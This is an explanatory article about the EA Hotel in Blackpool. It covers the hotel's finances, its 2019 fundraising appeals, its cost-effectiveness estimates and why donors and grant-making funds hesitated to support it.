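# The EA Hotel's funding shortfalls and fundraising appeals in 2019

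## The hotel, its founder's money and its running costs

The EA Hotel was a guest house in the English seaside resort of Blackpool that gave free or cheap room and board to people working on effective altruism projects. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing good that achieve the most per unit of money or time. Greg Colbourn, a former 3D-printing entrepreneur, bought the building in 2018 and paid most of the early bills. In 2019 the hotel twice came within weeks of giving its residents notice, and both times its organisers appealed for money on the EA Forum, the movement's public discussion site. The hotel survived and is now called the Centre for Enabling EA Learning and Research (CEEALAR). Its funding has since grown considerably. In late 2026 CEEALAR reported that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant-making programme, had recommended $885,000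 for it that year, including a $239,000 matching pledge.

Colbourn's money came from cryptocurrency investments that had done well by the end of 2017. He paid for the building by selling ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, and said he would have got twice as much for the ether three weeks later. The Times reported in September 2018 that the hotel cost £100,000. Colbourn put the price at £130,000, and the hotel's later accounts support his figure. *EA Hotel Fundraiser 6*, an appeal from 31 October 2019, lists the purchase at £132,276.95, including the survey and legal fees.

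Colbourn took possession of the hotel on 14 May 2018. On 4 June, *EA Hotel with free accommodation and board for two years* (Colbourn, 2018) publicly invited people to live there at no charge. One donor, Vipul Naik, dated the announcement to 18 June in *My Q1 2019 EA Hotel donation* (Naik, 2019), but the announcement's forum timestamp and one of its footnotes both give 4 June.

Hotels in Blackpool were cheap because foreign holidays had taken away much of the town's trade and, by the organisers' account, the council refused many owners permission to convert to housing. Large buildings stood empty with few buyers. Colbourn paid about £7,600 a bedroom for a hotel with 17 bedrooms, a dining room, a lounge and a bar. He reckoned that living costs in Manchester, an hour's drive away, were about double Blackpool's, and London's probably double again. This was also why he didn't just give people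 the money. A frugal Londoner might get by on £15,000 a year, and he expected to keep someone in Blackpool for £5,700, so the same sum would buy more than two and a half times as much working time. Naik recounts that people in the movement had been discussing a cheap place to live together since 2014 in a Facebook group, where Colbourn first mentioned buying a hotel.

### What residents received and who paid for a stay

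Residents could stay for up to two years and received a room, vegan meals, cleaning and laundry, plus £30 a week for other expenses. Colbourn asked them to pledge to work on doing the most good, but did not formally require them to produce more value than their stay cost. He called the project a form of hits-based giving, in which a funder backs many risky projects in the hope that a few large successes make up for the rest.

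Much of the work at the hotel was on AI safety. In *EA Hotel Fundraiser 7*, an appeal from 22 November 2019, the organisers attributed about 45% of all person-days (one person staying for one day) to AI safety and existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival. If every person-day cost the same, roughly £50,000 of the hotel's spending up to the end of October 2019 went to this work. One group, RAISE (Road to AI Safety Excellence), was a charity building a course on AI safety. It had the equivalent of 1.5 full-time staff, spread over several countries, before it moved into the hotel and 4.3 afterwards, but it later closed.

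Stays were free by default, but some residents paid. In a comment on a forum thread from spring 2019, *$100 Prize to Best Argument Against Donating to the EA Hotel*, Colbourn said that the hotel asked people with salaries, or with savings to last more than two years, to pay cost price. He put this at £10 a day in a comment on another thread from that spring, Milan Griffes's *Why is the EA Hotel having trouble fundraising*, and said that residents on salaries from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation in the movement, had been paying it. Payment was voluntary until November 2019, when the organisers described a stricter rule in *EA Hotel Fundraiser 7*. Every successful applicant got the first six weeks free. After that, anyone with a salary or two years' savings had to pay at least £12 a day, and the hotel took people's word about their means.

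### From £10,000 a month to £5,700

The published cost figures look inconsistent at first. Colbourn's plan of June 2018 assumed 16 residents in single rooms at £5,700 each per year, for a total budget of about £87,000, of which £30,000 was for staff. Filling the building to its limit of 35 people would have brought the cost down to about £4,000 each, because the manager's salary and most of the bills stay the same however many people come to dinner. At the turn of 2019, in the first appeal, the organisers gave £6,000 per resident per year and £10,000 a month for some 20 residents. Then in *EA Hotel Fundraiser 5* (2019), from 25 October, they reported costs of about £5,700 a month, based on the previous five months' spending. (The match with the 2018 figure is a coincidence. That one was for a single resident for a year, this one for the whole building for a month.)

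Part of the explanation is that the October figure is very probably net of residents' payments, although the organisers called it spending. When residents made about £4,000 in backdated payments a few days later, the organisers lowered the monthly cost for the past six months to about £5,100. Those payments would reduce the figure only if it were net, and £4,000 over six months is about £670 a month, close to the size of the cut.

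*EA Hotel Fundraiser 6* provides a second check. It gives totals from the hotel's opening to 31 October 2019 and separate figures for April to October, so the figures for the earlier months can be found by subtraction. All of these figures exclude the purchase of the building.

| Period | Spent | Paid by residents | Person-days | Cost per person-day | Same, less residents' payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
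| May 2018 to March 2019 (by subtraction) | £66,500 | £7,600 | 4,000 | £16.60 | £14.70 |
| April to October 2019 | £43,900 | £10,300 | 3,600 | £12.20 | £9.30 |
| Whole period | £110,400 | £17,900 | 7,600 | £14.50 | £12.20 |

From April to October the hotel spent about £6,300 a month and took in about £1,500 a month from residents, leaving a gap of £4,800, close to the revised £5,100. It spent about the same each month in the earlier period, when it averaged about 12 residents rather than 17. Some of the early money must have gone on repairs and furniture, so the two periods aren't fully comparable, but the similar spending is consistent with mostly fixed costs.

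Residents' payments therefore explain about £1,500 of the drop from £10,000. Lower occupancy might explain another £1,000. There were about three fewer residents than the 20 in the first appeal, and Colbourn estimated in a comment under *Why is the EA Hotel having trouble fundraising* that an extra resident cost about £4,000 a year when the hotel was three-quarters full. That leaves roughly £2,000 to £3,000 a month unexplained. Volunteers may have done work that the budget had priced as wages. Some residents may not have drawn the stipend, which for 17 people would come to about £2,200 a month. Neither of the October appeals splits spending into wages, food and stipends, so it is unclear how much each of these mattered.

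The £10,000 figure may also have been too high. It equals the monthly cost of 20 residents at £6,000 a year each, which suggests it was a budgeted amount rather than actual spending. By the end of March, Colbourn was quoting £8,000 a month, or £265 a day, and said costs in January and February had been a quarter lower after counting residents' payments. When Naik gave £3,200 on 31 March, he assumed costs of £240 a day and calculated that his donation would fund the hotel for 13 days. Colbourn replied that it would last about 20 days at the average cost for January to March, or 27 days at the cost for March alone, which implies about £160 and £120 a day. He attributed the lower costs to volunteer labour and higher contributions from guests.

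The cost per person-day is probably the most useful number for comparing the hotel with other uses of money, because it is based on what the organisers spent rather than what they expected to spend. At £14.50 a day, a full year comes to about £5,300. At the April to October rate, it comes to about £4,450. Both are below the £6,000 in the first appeal. Salaried residents paid £10 a day, which was less than the average cost but close to the roughly £11 a day that one more person added to the bills.

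### Who had paid by November 2019

Residents had contributed about £17,900 of the £110,400 spent by the end of October 2019. At £10 a day, that would cover some 1,800 person-days, a little under a quarter of all person-days. In a comment under *EA Hotel Fundraiser 5*, Colbourn said that more than 50 other people had donated about £36,000. Subtracting both sums from the total spent gives an estimate of about £56,500 for his own share.

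| Who paid | Amount | Share of running costs |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | £17,900 | 16% |
| More than 50 individual donors | £36,000 | 33% |
| Colbourn (estimate, by subtraction) | £56,500 | 51% |

The estimate is more likely to be too low than too high. Any of the £36,000 that was still in the bank on 31 October had not yet paid for anything, so Colbourn must have covered that much more of the spending. The categories may overlap too. At least one former resident had given the hotel considerably more than his stay cost, and if some residents' payments also appear among the donations, the subtraction counts them twice. In the extreme case, where all of them do, Colbourn's share would be about £74,000. (His later count, in a comment under *EA Hotel Fundraiser 6*, was £44,200 from 69 donors, but that takes in gifts that arrived in response to the October appeals and mostly paid for later months.)

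A figure in the £50,000s has some independent support. In the *$100 Prize* thread, in spring 2019, Colbourn wrote that donors had so far spent about £60,000 on the project. The table of costs gives £58,900 for the same point, after subtracting residents' payments. Most of that must have been his own money, because he had committed to funding the first year himself and, as Griffes observed in late March, the appeal then running had brought in little. From April to October the hotel needed about £33,600 beyond what residents paid, close to the £36,000 that other people gave. Colbourn therefore seems to have funded the first year almost alone, while small donors funded most of the summer, with him covering shortfalls.

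Including the building, the founder had put in about £189,000 of the roughly £243,000 total, or 78%, though he could sell the building. In June 2018 he had estimated that failure would cost him about £50,000, made up of a £20,000 loss on resale and up to £33,000 for six months of running a half-empty hotel. By October 2019 he had probably spent more than that on running costs alone, and the hotel was full for much of the time.

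### Runway

Runway is how long an organisation can keep operating on the money it has. It equals the cash in the bank divided by the monthly net cost. For example, a hotel that has £15,000, spends £6,500 a month and takes £1,500 a month from residents has a net cost of £5,000 a month and a runway of three months. A £5,000 gift would extend the runway by a month, and a £2,500 roof repair would shorten it by half a month. The shortfall is the part of monthly costs that expected income does not cover. If this hotel has no regular donors, its shortfall is the whole £5,000 net cost.

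The organisers described 18 months as the usual standard for a non-profit. A project like the EA Hotel has trouble getting near that, largely regardless of how well it is run. Its largest source of money was the savings of its founder, Colbourn, which in June 2018 were still tied to the price of cryptocurrency. He wrote then that the first year was funded and that the next few years were covered too, provided the markets kept at least a third of their value. In the comments under *EA Hotel Fundraiser 5*, he wrote that giving more would mean considering the loss of his own financial independence, and that he was "not quite ready to do that".

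Small donors could not easily build a reserve in his place. The average gift from the other individuals was at most about £700, so the hotel needed seven or more such gifts every month to cover its costs of £5,100. Few people had promised to give regularly, and it was hard to cut costs quickly because so many were fixed. Sending residents away would have saved money on food and stipends, but the hotel would still have had to pay for insurance, council tax and the manager's salary.

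In his announcement, Colbourn had allowed for giving rooms to paying guests instead of non-paying ones if necessary, "say if reserves drop below 12 months' runway". He calculated that charging double the cost price plus £30 a week for half the rooms would let the other half stay free. By the start of 2019 the hotel had enough money to last only until May, well below his threshold. Free stays remained the default, and the organisers asked for help on the EA Forum.

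## The appeal of early 2019 and the case it made

The organisers launched the appeal in the last days of December 2018 and meant to run it through January. They wrote that the hotel was full and sought £130,000 to extend its runway to 18 months. With £300,000, they could also buy the derelict hotel next door and take in up to 15 more people.

They gave no breakdown of either sum, but their other figures suggest how they reached both. If the hotel had enough money for January to May, it needed funding for another 13 months to reach 18, which at the stated £10,000 a month comes to £130,000. The larger target seems to add the cost of expanding into the building next door, which was on sale for £50,000 to £55,000 and needed about £20,000 of initial repairs. Fifteen more residents at £6,000 a year each would cost £97,500 over the same 13 months. With the building priced at the middle of its range,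 these extras total £170,000, exactly the difference between the targets. Naik instead read the smaller target as the cost of a full 18 months. That would be about £7,200 a month, which is closer to what the hotel actually spent but doesn't match the monthly cost in the appeal.

One commenter wanted to fund the existing hotel but not an expansion, at least until someone had done a careful cost-benefit analysis. Colbourn replied that he could keep the funds separate in theory, but in practice money given for one would partly free up money for the other. The more other people paid towards the bills, the more likely he was to spend his own savings on the building next door. He thought the purchase was fairly safe because prices could hardly fall much further. Connecting the buildings with a door in the shared wall would raise capacity by about 75% with the same kitchen, laundry and staff.

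The organisers hoped to expand well beyond one more building. The vacant and half-used hotels on their street could house over 300 people, and they hoped Blackpool might one day rival London and the San Francisco Bay Area as a centre of the movement. They included the small chance of this in the hotel's expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probability. This mostly failed to persuade donors. In April, in a comment under *Why is the EA Hotel having trouble fundraising*, Colbourn wrote that he had hoped hits-based giving and the idea of a community hub would appeal more than they had.

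### The survey of residents

The organisers had promised to follow the opening post with a statistical analysis of the hotel's impact. It took longer than they expected, so they published a survey of residents in the meantime. Nineteen of the 20 people living at the hotel on 22 January answered. Seven worked for an EA organisation and paid for at least part of their stay. Three had held such a job or received a grant in the past, five had applied for one without success so far, and four had never applied. Thirteen listed AI safety or the far future among their interests.

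The most important answers for a donor were about what residents would have done without the hotel. Fifteen of the 19 said they would have been doing the same work, but most of them would have had to take a part-time job or run down their savings. These 15 said that the hotel let them do, on average, 2.2 times as much of the work. On these figures, a little over half of the work they did at the hotel was extra.

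Of the other four, two would have taken regular jobs and donated $6,000 a year between them, one would have gone into the civil service, and one would have studied AI safety.

The 2.2 average is weak evidence because it comes from only 15 answers, all from people who were living at the hotel, mostly for free, and knew that it needed money. The organisers did not publish the spread of the answers. If 14 residents had said 1.6 and one had said 10, the average would be about 2.2.

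### How the organisers estimated the hotel's value

In March the organisers published the first half of the promised analysis. Toon Alfrink, who had founded RAISE and managed the hotel part-time, developed the method. Residents' projects ranged from AI safety to animal welfare, and the organisers saw no way to measure them all on one scale. Instead they compared the hotel with another use of the same money. A donor could give to an established EA organisation, which would hire somebody, or to the hotel, which would house more residents. In both cases what counts is the value of the person's work minus the value of what that person would otherwise have done. Dividing the hotel's result by the other organisation's gives the relative value:

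```
relative value = (C_hire / C_resident)
                 × (V_resident − V_resident_otherwise)
                 / (V_hire − V_hire_otherwise)
```

C is the yearly cost of one person and V is the expected value of that person's work. The size of the donation cancels out. A result above 1 means the hotel is the better use of the money. The formula assumes that the other organisation is short of money and would spend the donation on hiring. It also assumes that each extra resident costs the same, which the organisers considered conservative because the cost per resident falls as the hotel fills.

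They then treated the value of a person's work as the product of three factors. One is the quality of the work, which covers the project and the person's judgement. To assess quality separately, a donor has to imagine the resident with an ordinary home to look after, office and social life, because the other two factors cover the hotel's help.

The next factor is productive hours. Residents reported an average of 40 a week and thought they would have managed 29 otherwise. The organisers left the hours for a hire unspecified instead of using 29, because that figure was for people working from home and someone in a good office would probably do more.

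The last factor is the size of a person's professional network, which the organisers defined as everyone who roughly knows the person's work and whose work the person roughly knows. They assumed that a network's value grows with the logarithm of its size, so going from 10 contacts to 100 helps as much as going from 100 to 1,000. Residents said the hotel had added an average of about 21 people to their networks, which hardly changes the result for somebody who already knows a lot of people.

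The organisers went through 20 cases to estimate what residents would have done without the hotel, scoring each alternative against the person's work there. Fifteen people would have done work of the same quality, scored at 1. Three would have had normal jobs outside the movement, scored at 0.1, and one would have looked for opportunities within it, scored at 0.5. The last would have done AI capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful. The organisers considered this as harmful as the hotel work was useful and scored it at −1. These scores average 0.74, but the organisers' estimate was five-sixths, or 0.83. Leaving out the capabilities researcher gives 0.83 and dropping the minus sign gives 0.84, so one of these probably explains the gap. The higher number makes the hotel look slightly worse, because it implies that residents would have achieved more without it.

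They asked each donor to guess the quality of a resident's work relative to a hire's, saying only that the ratio was obviously between 0.01 and 100. Their sense was that most projects at the hotel weren't necessarily worse, but they thought a formal estimate was nearly impossible and suggested that this ratio might be the crux of the calculation. For residents who were still studying, they suggested discounting the guess by 10% or 20% for each year before the real work began. Two years of study would reduce it to 0.81 or 0.64 of its value.

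The instructions for guessing had donors divide the impact of one extra employee by the impact of one extra guest, when they should have divided the guest's impact by the employee's. A donor who thought a guest's work was worth a fifth of an employee's would have got 5 instead of 0.2, and the formula would have made the hotel look 25 times better than the donor believed.

### A worked example

In the *$100 Prize* post, the forum user Grue Slinky compared a resident at £6,000 a year with a hire at £60,000, and admitted making up the second figure. To illustrate with these figures, suppose the hire and the resident work the same hours and each have 100 professional contacts, and the hire would do half as much good without the job. If the hire's work has a value of 1, hiring this person adds 0.5.

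If q is the quality of the resident's work relative to the hire's, the resident produces q at the hotel. Elsewhere, the resident would work at five-sixths of the quality, do 1/2.2 as much, and have a network worth about 95% as much (79 contacts instead of 100, on the logarithmic scale). Multiplying q by these three factors gives 0.36q, so the hotel adds 0.64q. The relative value is 10 × 0.64q / 0.5, or 12.8q.

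If the resident's work is as good as the hire's, a pound given to the hotel does almost 13 times as much good as one given to the other organisation. The two donations do equal good when q is about 0.08. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Relative value | q at which the two are equal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8q | 0.08 |
| Residents' other work at 0.74 of the quality, not five-sixths | 13.6q | 0.07 |
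| Residents would otherwise work 29 hours against 40 | 8.5q | 0.12 |
| The hire costs £30,000 | 6.4q | 0.16 |
| The hire would do no good without the job | 6.4q | 0.16 |
| The hire would do 90% as much good without the job | 64q | 0.02 |

The survey produced two different answers to what seems like one question about hours. Forty hours is about 1.4 times 29, well short of 2.2. The organisers noticed that the 2.2 didn't fit the formula cleanly, since for some residents it also reflected a change in the kind of work, which the quality factor already covers. They still used it to estimate what residents would otherwise have done.

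Even so, most of these changes move the result by a factor of two or less. Combining the three that hurt the hotel gives a relative value of 2.1q, so the hotel still comes out ahead if a resident's work is worth about half a hire's. By contrast, the organisers' bounds on q span a factor of 10,000, and across that range the relative value runs from 0.13 to 1,280. The only other input that can change the result that much is how replaceable the hire is. If somebody would do nearly as much good without the job, paying for the job adds almost nothing, and any alternative compares very favourably.

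So the formula's result is mostly the donor's own opinion of the residents, multiplied by about ten because the hotel was cheap. It is useful for showing how low that opinion could go before the hotel stopped being worth funding. But it gave no reason to change their mind to a donor who thought a typical resident's project was worth a twentieth of a hire's work.

The organisers planned to address the uncertainty in a second part. They would run a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges, and publish an online calculator so donors could try their own numbers. In October 2019, *EA Hotel Fundraiser 5* still listed this as the proposed ninth post in the series. The ninth post, *CEEALAR Fundraiser 9* (2020), came out in November 2020 and listed residents' outputs instead. The second part seems never to have appeared. Alfrink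 had by then taken full responsibility for the first part, after an anonymous commenter called it close to incoherent as a pitch.

### The March warning and the first list of outputs

Below the algebra, the organisers wrote that the hotel was critically low on funds, with a shortfall of about £5,000 a month from May onward, and that they would have to start giving guests notice in one month. Since December, the appeal had offered readers a plan, a survey and an incomplete calculation. Several readers wanted to know what the residents had produced.

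The organisers answered on 30 March with *EA Hotel Fundraiser 4* (2019). For the roughly 4,000 person-days that residents had spent at the hotel by then, or about 11 person-years, they listed:

- three EA organisations that they considered able to grow
- one online course, RAISE's, produced almost entirely at the hotel
- 29 posts on the EA Forum and LessWrong, a related discussion site, with about 1,000 karma (net votes from readers) in total
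- four retreats hosted and two organised
- 12 online courses taken
- two internships and one job at EA organisations

The organisers warned against judging the hotel by output per pound, pointing out that sending someone to prison would score even better because it's free. They suggested looking at output per person per day. On that measure the posts come to between two and three per person-year, though much of the residents' work wasn't meant to produce posts. Some had spent months on unpublished projects, and others had mostly read, talked or done self-therapy. When a reader asked how long each person had stayed, the organisers refused to say, arguing that it would push residents towards work that is easy to measure.

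The karma was unevenly spread. Alfrink and another resident, Matt Goldenberg, wrote 11 of the 29 posts and earned a little over half of it. The 12 posts listed under AI safety earned about a fifth. Another sixth or so went to two posts on animal welfare by Saulius Šimčikas. A commenter from Rethink Charity, an EA organisation, pointed out that he had written both while employed there on a salary, though the hotel may also have helped him.

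Only two residents estimated what they would have written without the hotel. Chris Leong gave each of six posts a 50% to 90% chance of being written anyway. Those probabilities add up to about four posts, which implies that the hotel was responsible for the other two and that he wrote 1.5 times as much there as he otherwise would have. Magnus Vinding was 99% sure that he would have written his one listed post anyway, though he thought there was a 50% chance that the hotel had prompted the idea for a book. Two people are too few to refute a survey of 19, but both of their estimates for posts are below the 2.2 average.

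### How the hotel got through the spring

Naik made his £3,200 donation, which cost him $4,306.14, the day after the list came out. He had looked at the appeal in January but didn't think about it again until the burst of forum posts in late March. *The Case for The EA Hotel* (2019) convinced him to donate. In it, Goldenberg argued that the movement had more potential than it was using and that the hotel was an effective way to close the gap.

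Naik gave reasons unrelated to the formula. He liked that Colbourn had put his own money into the building and the first year's costs, that the hotel had filled up quickly, and that its residents were happy with it. He also found it easy to see what his money would buy. He had considered giving $1,500 to $4,000 but gave slightly more, partly because one week of the hotel's costs seemed too little to be worth the trouble and two weeks seemed enough. He hoped a gift of this size would show others that outsiders were willing to fund the hotel. The appeal's poor progress worried him, but he remembered that REACH, a community space in Berkeley, had looked close to failure in mid-2018 before it received a wave of pledges.

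Other people gave through GoFundMe, Patreon (for monthly support) or bank transfer. The organisers added a PayPal pool after a reader said they had tried to give $100 but were put off by having to find and type in a credit card number. The reader donated once the pool was set up.

*EA Hotel Fundraiser 4* puts the shortfall at about £4,000 a month from July, whereas the March warning put it at £5,000 a month from May. The organisers may have updated that line after publishing, because Naik, writing a day or two later, still expected the money to run out in May. Delaying the shortfall by two months would have taken roughly £8,000 to £10,000, so his gift covered about a third of that. Other donors, Colbourn and lower running costs must account for the rest, but the hotel's posts don't break down the amounts. They also don't list the other large gifts of that spring, so Naik's is the only one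 with a clear date and amount.

The hotel was still not secure. The Long-Term Future Fund had just turned it down, and in the comments on the list of outputs, one of the organisers put its chance of surviving until the fund's next grant round at over 75%. It did survive, but only month by month. Based on the accounts in *EA Hotel Fundraiser 6*, Naik's gift was about a tenth of what the hotel needed from April to October beyond residents' payments.

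Donors other than Colbourn had given roughly £36,000 by the autumn. Even if all of that came in response to the appeal, it was only 28% of the smaller target. The hotel had spent most of it on bills as it arrived, and still could not afford the building next door.

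## Why many donors and grant-makers did not give

On 26 March 2019, Milan Griffes started a forum thread called *Why is the EA Hotel having trouble fundraising*. Within a day, Grue Slinky had offered $100 for the best argument against donating, to be chosen by readers' votes over one week. Anonymous entries were welcome because it is awkward to tell people publicly that their work isn't worth funding.

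Grue Slinky, who had booked a stay at the hotel, suspected that most of the people excited about it might want to live there. People who need free rent rarely have much to donate, so enthusiasm on the forum was a poor predictor of donations. This would explain how the hotel could be full but short of money, though not why people who did have money didn't give.

### The 10% test

In *$100 Prize to Best Argument Against Donating to the EA Hotel*, Grue Slinky compared two ways to spend £60,000. If a resident costs a tenth as much as a hire, the money pays for either one researcher who has passed an EA organisation's hiring process or ten who haven't. If each resident has a probability p of being as good as the hire and otherwise achieves nothing, the ten together are worth 10p hires, so funding them is better when p is above 10%.

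The threshold depends heavily on what the unsuccessful residents do. If each does harm equal to a tenth of the good a hire does, p has to exceed 18%. If each does a twentieth as much good as a hire, p has to exceed only about 5%. The threshold also depends on the hire's salary. At £30,000, the same money would fund one hire or five residents, and the threshold doubles to 20%. The test leaves out what anyone would have done otherwise, which the organisers' relative-value formula included.

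Grue Slinky thought p was probably high enough. Forum posts that spring had described how hard it was to get a job at an EA organisation, which suggested that employers were turning away many capable people. But nobody could easily pick those people out, so a donor who wanted to fund them would also have to fund a larger number of less able people who looked similar.

Peter McCluskey won the prize with 33 votes, and the runners-up tied at 21. He was moderately confident that funding one well-vetted researcher was better than funding ten people chosen at random. When he began investing in startups, he backed anyone with a good idea. This worked poorly, and he switched to looking for unusually competent founders. He expected the best 5% of early-stage charities to be worth more than ten times the average.

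That estimate is very close to Grue Slinky's threshold. If the best projects were worth exactly ten times the average, a donor would have no reason to prefer one of them to ten average projects. So McCluskey's argument works only if the ratio is clearly above ten and somebody can recognise the best projects in advance. He found judging founders hard and wasn't willing to do it often, so he relied on hints, such as the hotel's emphasis on cheap rent, which the people whose judgement he most respected seemed to consider a minor matter. This was probably the weakest part of his case. Someone who worked at Founders Pledge, an EA organisation in London, replied that rents there had a profound effect on the staff's lives, and Naik wrote in *My Q1 2019 EA Hotel donation* that he had heard the same concern from people at every level of success.

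Neither Grue Slinky nor McCluskey had data on whether the hotel's residents were better than people chosen at random. Grue Slinky took their willingness to move to Blackpool as a modest sign of commitment. McCluskey could imagine that the hotel attracted better people than average, but found it just as easy to imagine that it mainly attracted those who weren't good enough for a top organisation. An earlier critic, whom Grue Slinky quoted as the most careful so far, had said that commitment was the wrong thing to look for, because the work was so hard that exceptional ability mattered more. This critic didn't hold the lack of results against a hotel that had been open for eight months, but saw nothing in its record to change a sceptic's mind.

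### Self-study, low standards and weak feedback

In the most upvoted comment under Griffes's question, an anonymous reader complained that residents' main reported activity was "self-study", usually of something related to AI and often vaguely described. The reader added that a more traditional word for this was "unemployed", and said the hotel seemed to have admitted almost anyone familiar with the movement, including people writing a novel about AI alignment and a mobile game.

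Colbourn answered that the bar could be low because residents cost so little, and that the hotel would raise it as demand grew. Alfrink defended the odd projects as hits-based giving, arguing that with 20 rooms, somebody should be making strange gambles. Another trustee pointed out that the movement would look very different if the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had never written one particular novel. These replies defend the novel better than the self-study. A strange project might be a hit, but a donor can't tell whether a year of private reading is producing anything useful unless somebody checks.

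Goldenberg gave a fuller defence of the low bar in *The Case for The EA Hotel*. He described a "chasm" between having talent and having enough of a track record to win a first grant. He thought first-time founders were very hard to judge in advance, so the hotel was right to accept everyone while it had space and then judge them by their progress. His model was the Founders Institute, a startup programme that by his account admits most applicants but graduates only about 30%. The hotel had weekly check-ins and was planning stricter ones.

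A reader then asked whether the hotel had ever told anyone to leave because of poor progress. The answer was that it probably hadn't, though the trustees were working on standards. This weakens the analogy with the Founders Institute, which can admit nearly everyone because it later drops 70% of them, whereas the hotel seems to have dropped nobody in its first ten months.

Another reader who answered Griffes thought the hotel wasn't as good an opportunity as the top charities, mainly because residents would get too little expert feedback from housemates who worked on different subjects and had an incentive to be nice. Alfrink, then the interim manager, said he gave each resident about 15 minutes of feedback a week and conceded that a boss would usually give more and know the field better. But residents also commented on each other's drafts and gave talks, and on average they had 4.6 years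 of university education and 4.8 years of work experience. Because mentors were scarce across the movement, Alfrink thought the alternative to the hotel was sitting at home waiting for one, while the reader thought it was a course or a job outside the movement, where people would learn more. The hotel's January survey doesn't fit either view well, since most residents said that without the hotel they would have carried on with the same work at a slower pace.

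Some projects might also do harm, which could make the hotel fail the 10% test. Grue Slinky argued that living with other people in the movement made this less likely, because many pitfalls are hard to foresee but easy to understand once someone points them out. On this view, a middling researcher among friends might be safer than a brilliant one working alone. Jonas Vollmer, who had advised the hotel on admissions, was less optimistic, because people often ignore criticism when they have already put a lot into a project or want to save face. He tentatively thought that some residents' work carried a high risk of harm and that other residents' work had great potential. He didn't want to discuss individual projects in public, and suggested that this might be partly why the arguments against the hotel looked unconvincing. If he was right, sceptical donors had a stronger case in mind than the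 one made in the threads.

Colbourn was designing a scale from −5 to +5 for rating applicants and current projects, partly on Vollmer's advice. A score of +1 would mean that supporting the work did as much good as giving the same money to GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to very poor people. Residents who fell below +1 would have three months to improve or change direction.

Part of the problem was how the hotel's case was presented. The anonymous reader wanted one sentence or paragraph on why the hotel deserved money, rather than the value estimate. Alfrink took the blame for the estimate. Another reader found Goldenberg's essay the most persuasive case so far "by a large margin".

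### Why not fund the residents directly, or charge them?

Several people argued that a donor who had to judge the residents could give the money directly to the best one instead. One of them was Aaron Gertler, who worked for the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), one of the movement's central organisations, but was speaking for himself. He also thought the hotel had a lot of competition, since $10,000 could fund one person's stay for 1.3 years or pay for events at which several hundred people would hear about effective altruism and make a first donation. Few people made large gifts to this sort of project, so he wasn't surprised that only a small fraction of them chose the hotel.

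Colbourn replied in the *$100 Prize* thread that funding the hotel was like buying a venture capital firm's whole portfolio, whereas choosing individuals meant doing an angel investor's work, which takes much more time. Donors were free to sponsor particular residents, but something had to bring those people together first. The comparison would have been stronger if the hotel had been more selective, because investors pay a venture capital firm largely for its judgement about which companies to reject.

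Brendon Wong, another entrant, argued that the hotel should charge its residents. He calculated that 13 weeks of work at $15 an hour would pay for a year's stay, though this ignores tax and living costs during those weeks. Those who couldn't afford it could apply to a grant programme, where professional evaluators would decide whose work deserved support. He also thought many residents could live with parents or friends for free, in which case the hotel was spending the movement's money unnecessarily.

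Colbourn said the hotel would probably never have started if it had charged everyone from the beginning. The hotel was willing to cover similar living costs for people elsewhere, but nobody had taken up the offer. When the question of charging came up again in October, under *EA Hotel Fundraiser 5*, the organisers said that charging by default would put off the people who stood to gain most, and compared it to saving a scholarship by asking its recipients to pay.

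The two sides partly agreed about what guests should pay. One reader suggested making cost price the default and awarding free places by need and merit. The organisers answered that the charity they were setting up would work in much the same way. Cost price was about half the market rate, so guests paying it would still be subsidised and would have to apply for the subsidy. Naik, too, thought the hotel might last longer with fewer free places, but he wanted it to have enough money to make the change gradually.

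### No tax relief and no track record

Some people were willing to give but held back for practical reasons. According to one reply to Griffes, the hotel had no charitable status, so gifts to it earned no tax relief, and a few donors had made their gifts conditional on its getting that status. The hotel's lack of a fundraising history also deterred at least one large donor.

In Britain a registered charity can usually reclaim basic-rate tax on a taxpayer's gift, which adds 25p to each pound. If all of the roughly £36,000 that individuals had given by early November 2019 had qualified, the hotel would have received another £9,000, less than two months' running costs. The donations people didn't make may therefore have mattered more than the missing tax relief, but the organisers didn't say how large those donations would have been.

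Registration took much longer than the organisers expected, which they attributed to the project being so unusual. In October they hoped, at best, to finish by the end of the year, and some donors were still waiting. They had looked for a fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that accepts gifts on a project's behalf, but the organisations they asked could generally hold the money only until the hotel itself became a non-profit. A few donors could avoid the problem by swapping donations, so that someone who can claim tax relief gives to another donor's chosen charity while that donor gives to the hotel. One reader offered to do this with people in countries such as Sweden, where gifts earned no tax relief.

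Donors also had to guess what other donors would do. A monthly supporter of the hotel explained in the prize thread that a month's funding pays for a month of residents' work, but does far more good if the hotel survives long enough to build a record and other people copy it. Donors who expect the hotel to close anyway can't count on that larger benefit and may sensibly give elsewhere. The anonymous reader had noticed that many current and former residents hadn't given even £5, which can't have encouraged anyone. Alfrink refused to ask them to give because he thought token gifts would only manipulate appearances. A trustee argued that the lack of support was a reason to give, since it made the hotel more neglected. That argument applies to funding the next month's work, but not to the hotel's long-term prospects.

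Colbourn had considered collecting pledges that donors would pay only if the total reached a target, which would have dealt with this directly. He decided the hotel could probably manage without them, because a few people had recently shown interest in giving four-figure sums.

### What the Meta Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund decided

One large grant could have solved most of these problems. The EA Meta Fund, which paid for projects that support the movement itself, seemed to the organisers the most natural source, but its managers turned the hotel down in March 2019. Its *March 2019* (2019) announcement lists ten grants worth $512,000. The largest, $170,000 for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, was almost exactly the hotel's smaller target of £130,000.

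The hotel asked the Meta Fund for feedback and got none. In July Colbourn applied for money to open a separate hotel in Blackpool for workshops and retreats, and the fund rejected that without comment too, so its reasons for both decisions are unknown. He described the rejections in a comment on the November payout report by Ding, Foster and colleagues (2019). A committee member replied that good feedback was hard to give, and that perhaps a fifth of applicants received any. Another reader defended the silence, arguing that advising projects the fund was unlikely ever to support would take time from other work.

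The Long-Term Future Fund, which grants donors' money to work on the long-run future, including AI safety, was more open. Its *April 2019* (2019) announcement covers 21 grants worth $875,150, none of them to the hotel. Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's managers, then published his feedback to Colbourn, with Colbourn's permission. He found the hotel "broadly pretty promising". He thought it could support people who ran out of money while trying something risky, and that the movement should reward Colbourn for acting on an idea that others had discussed for years.

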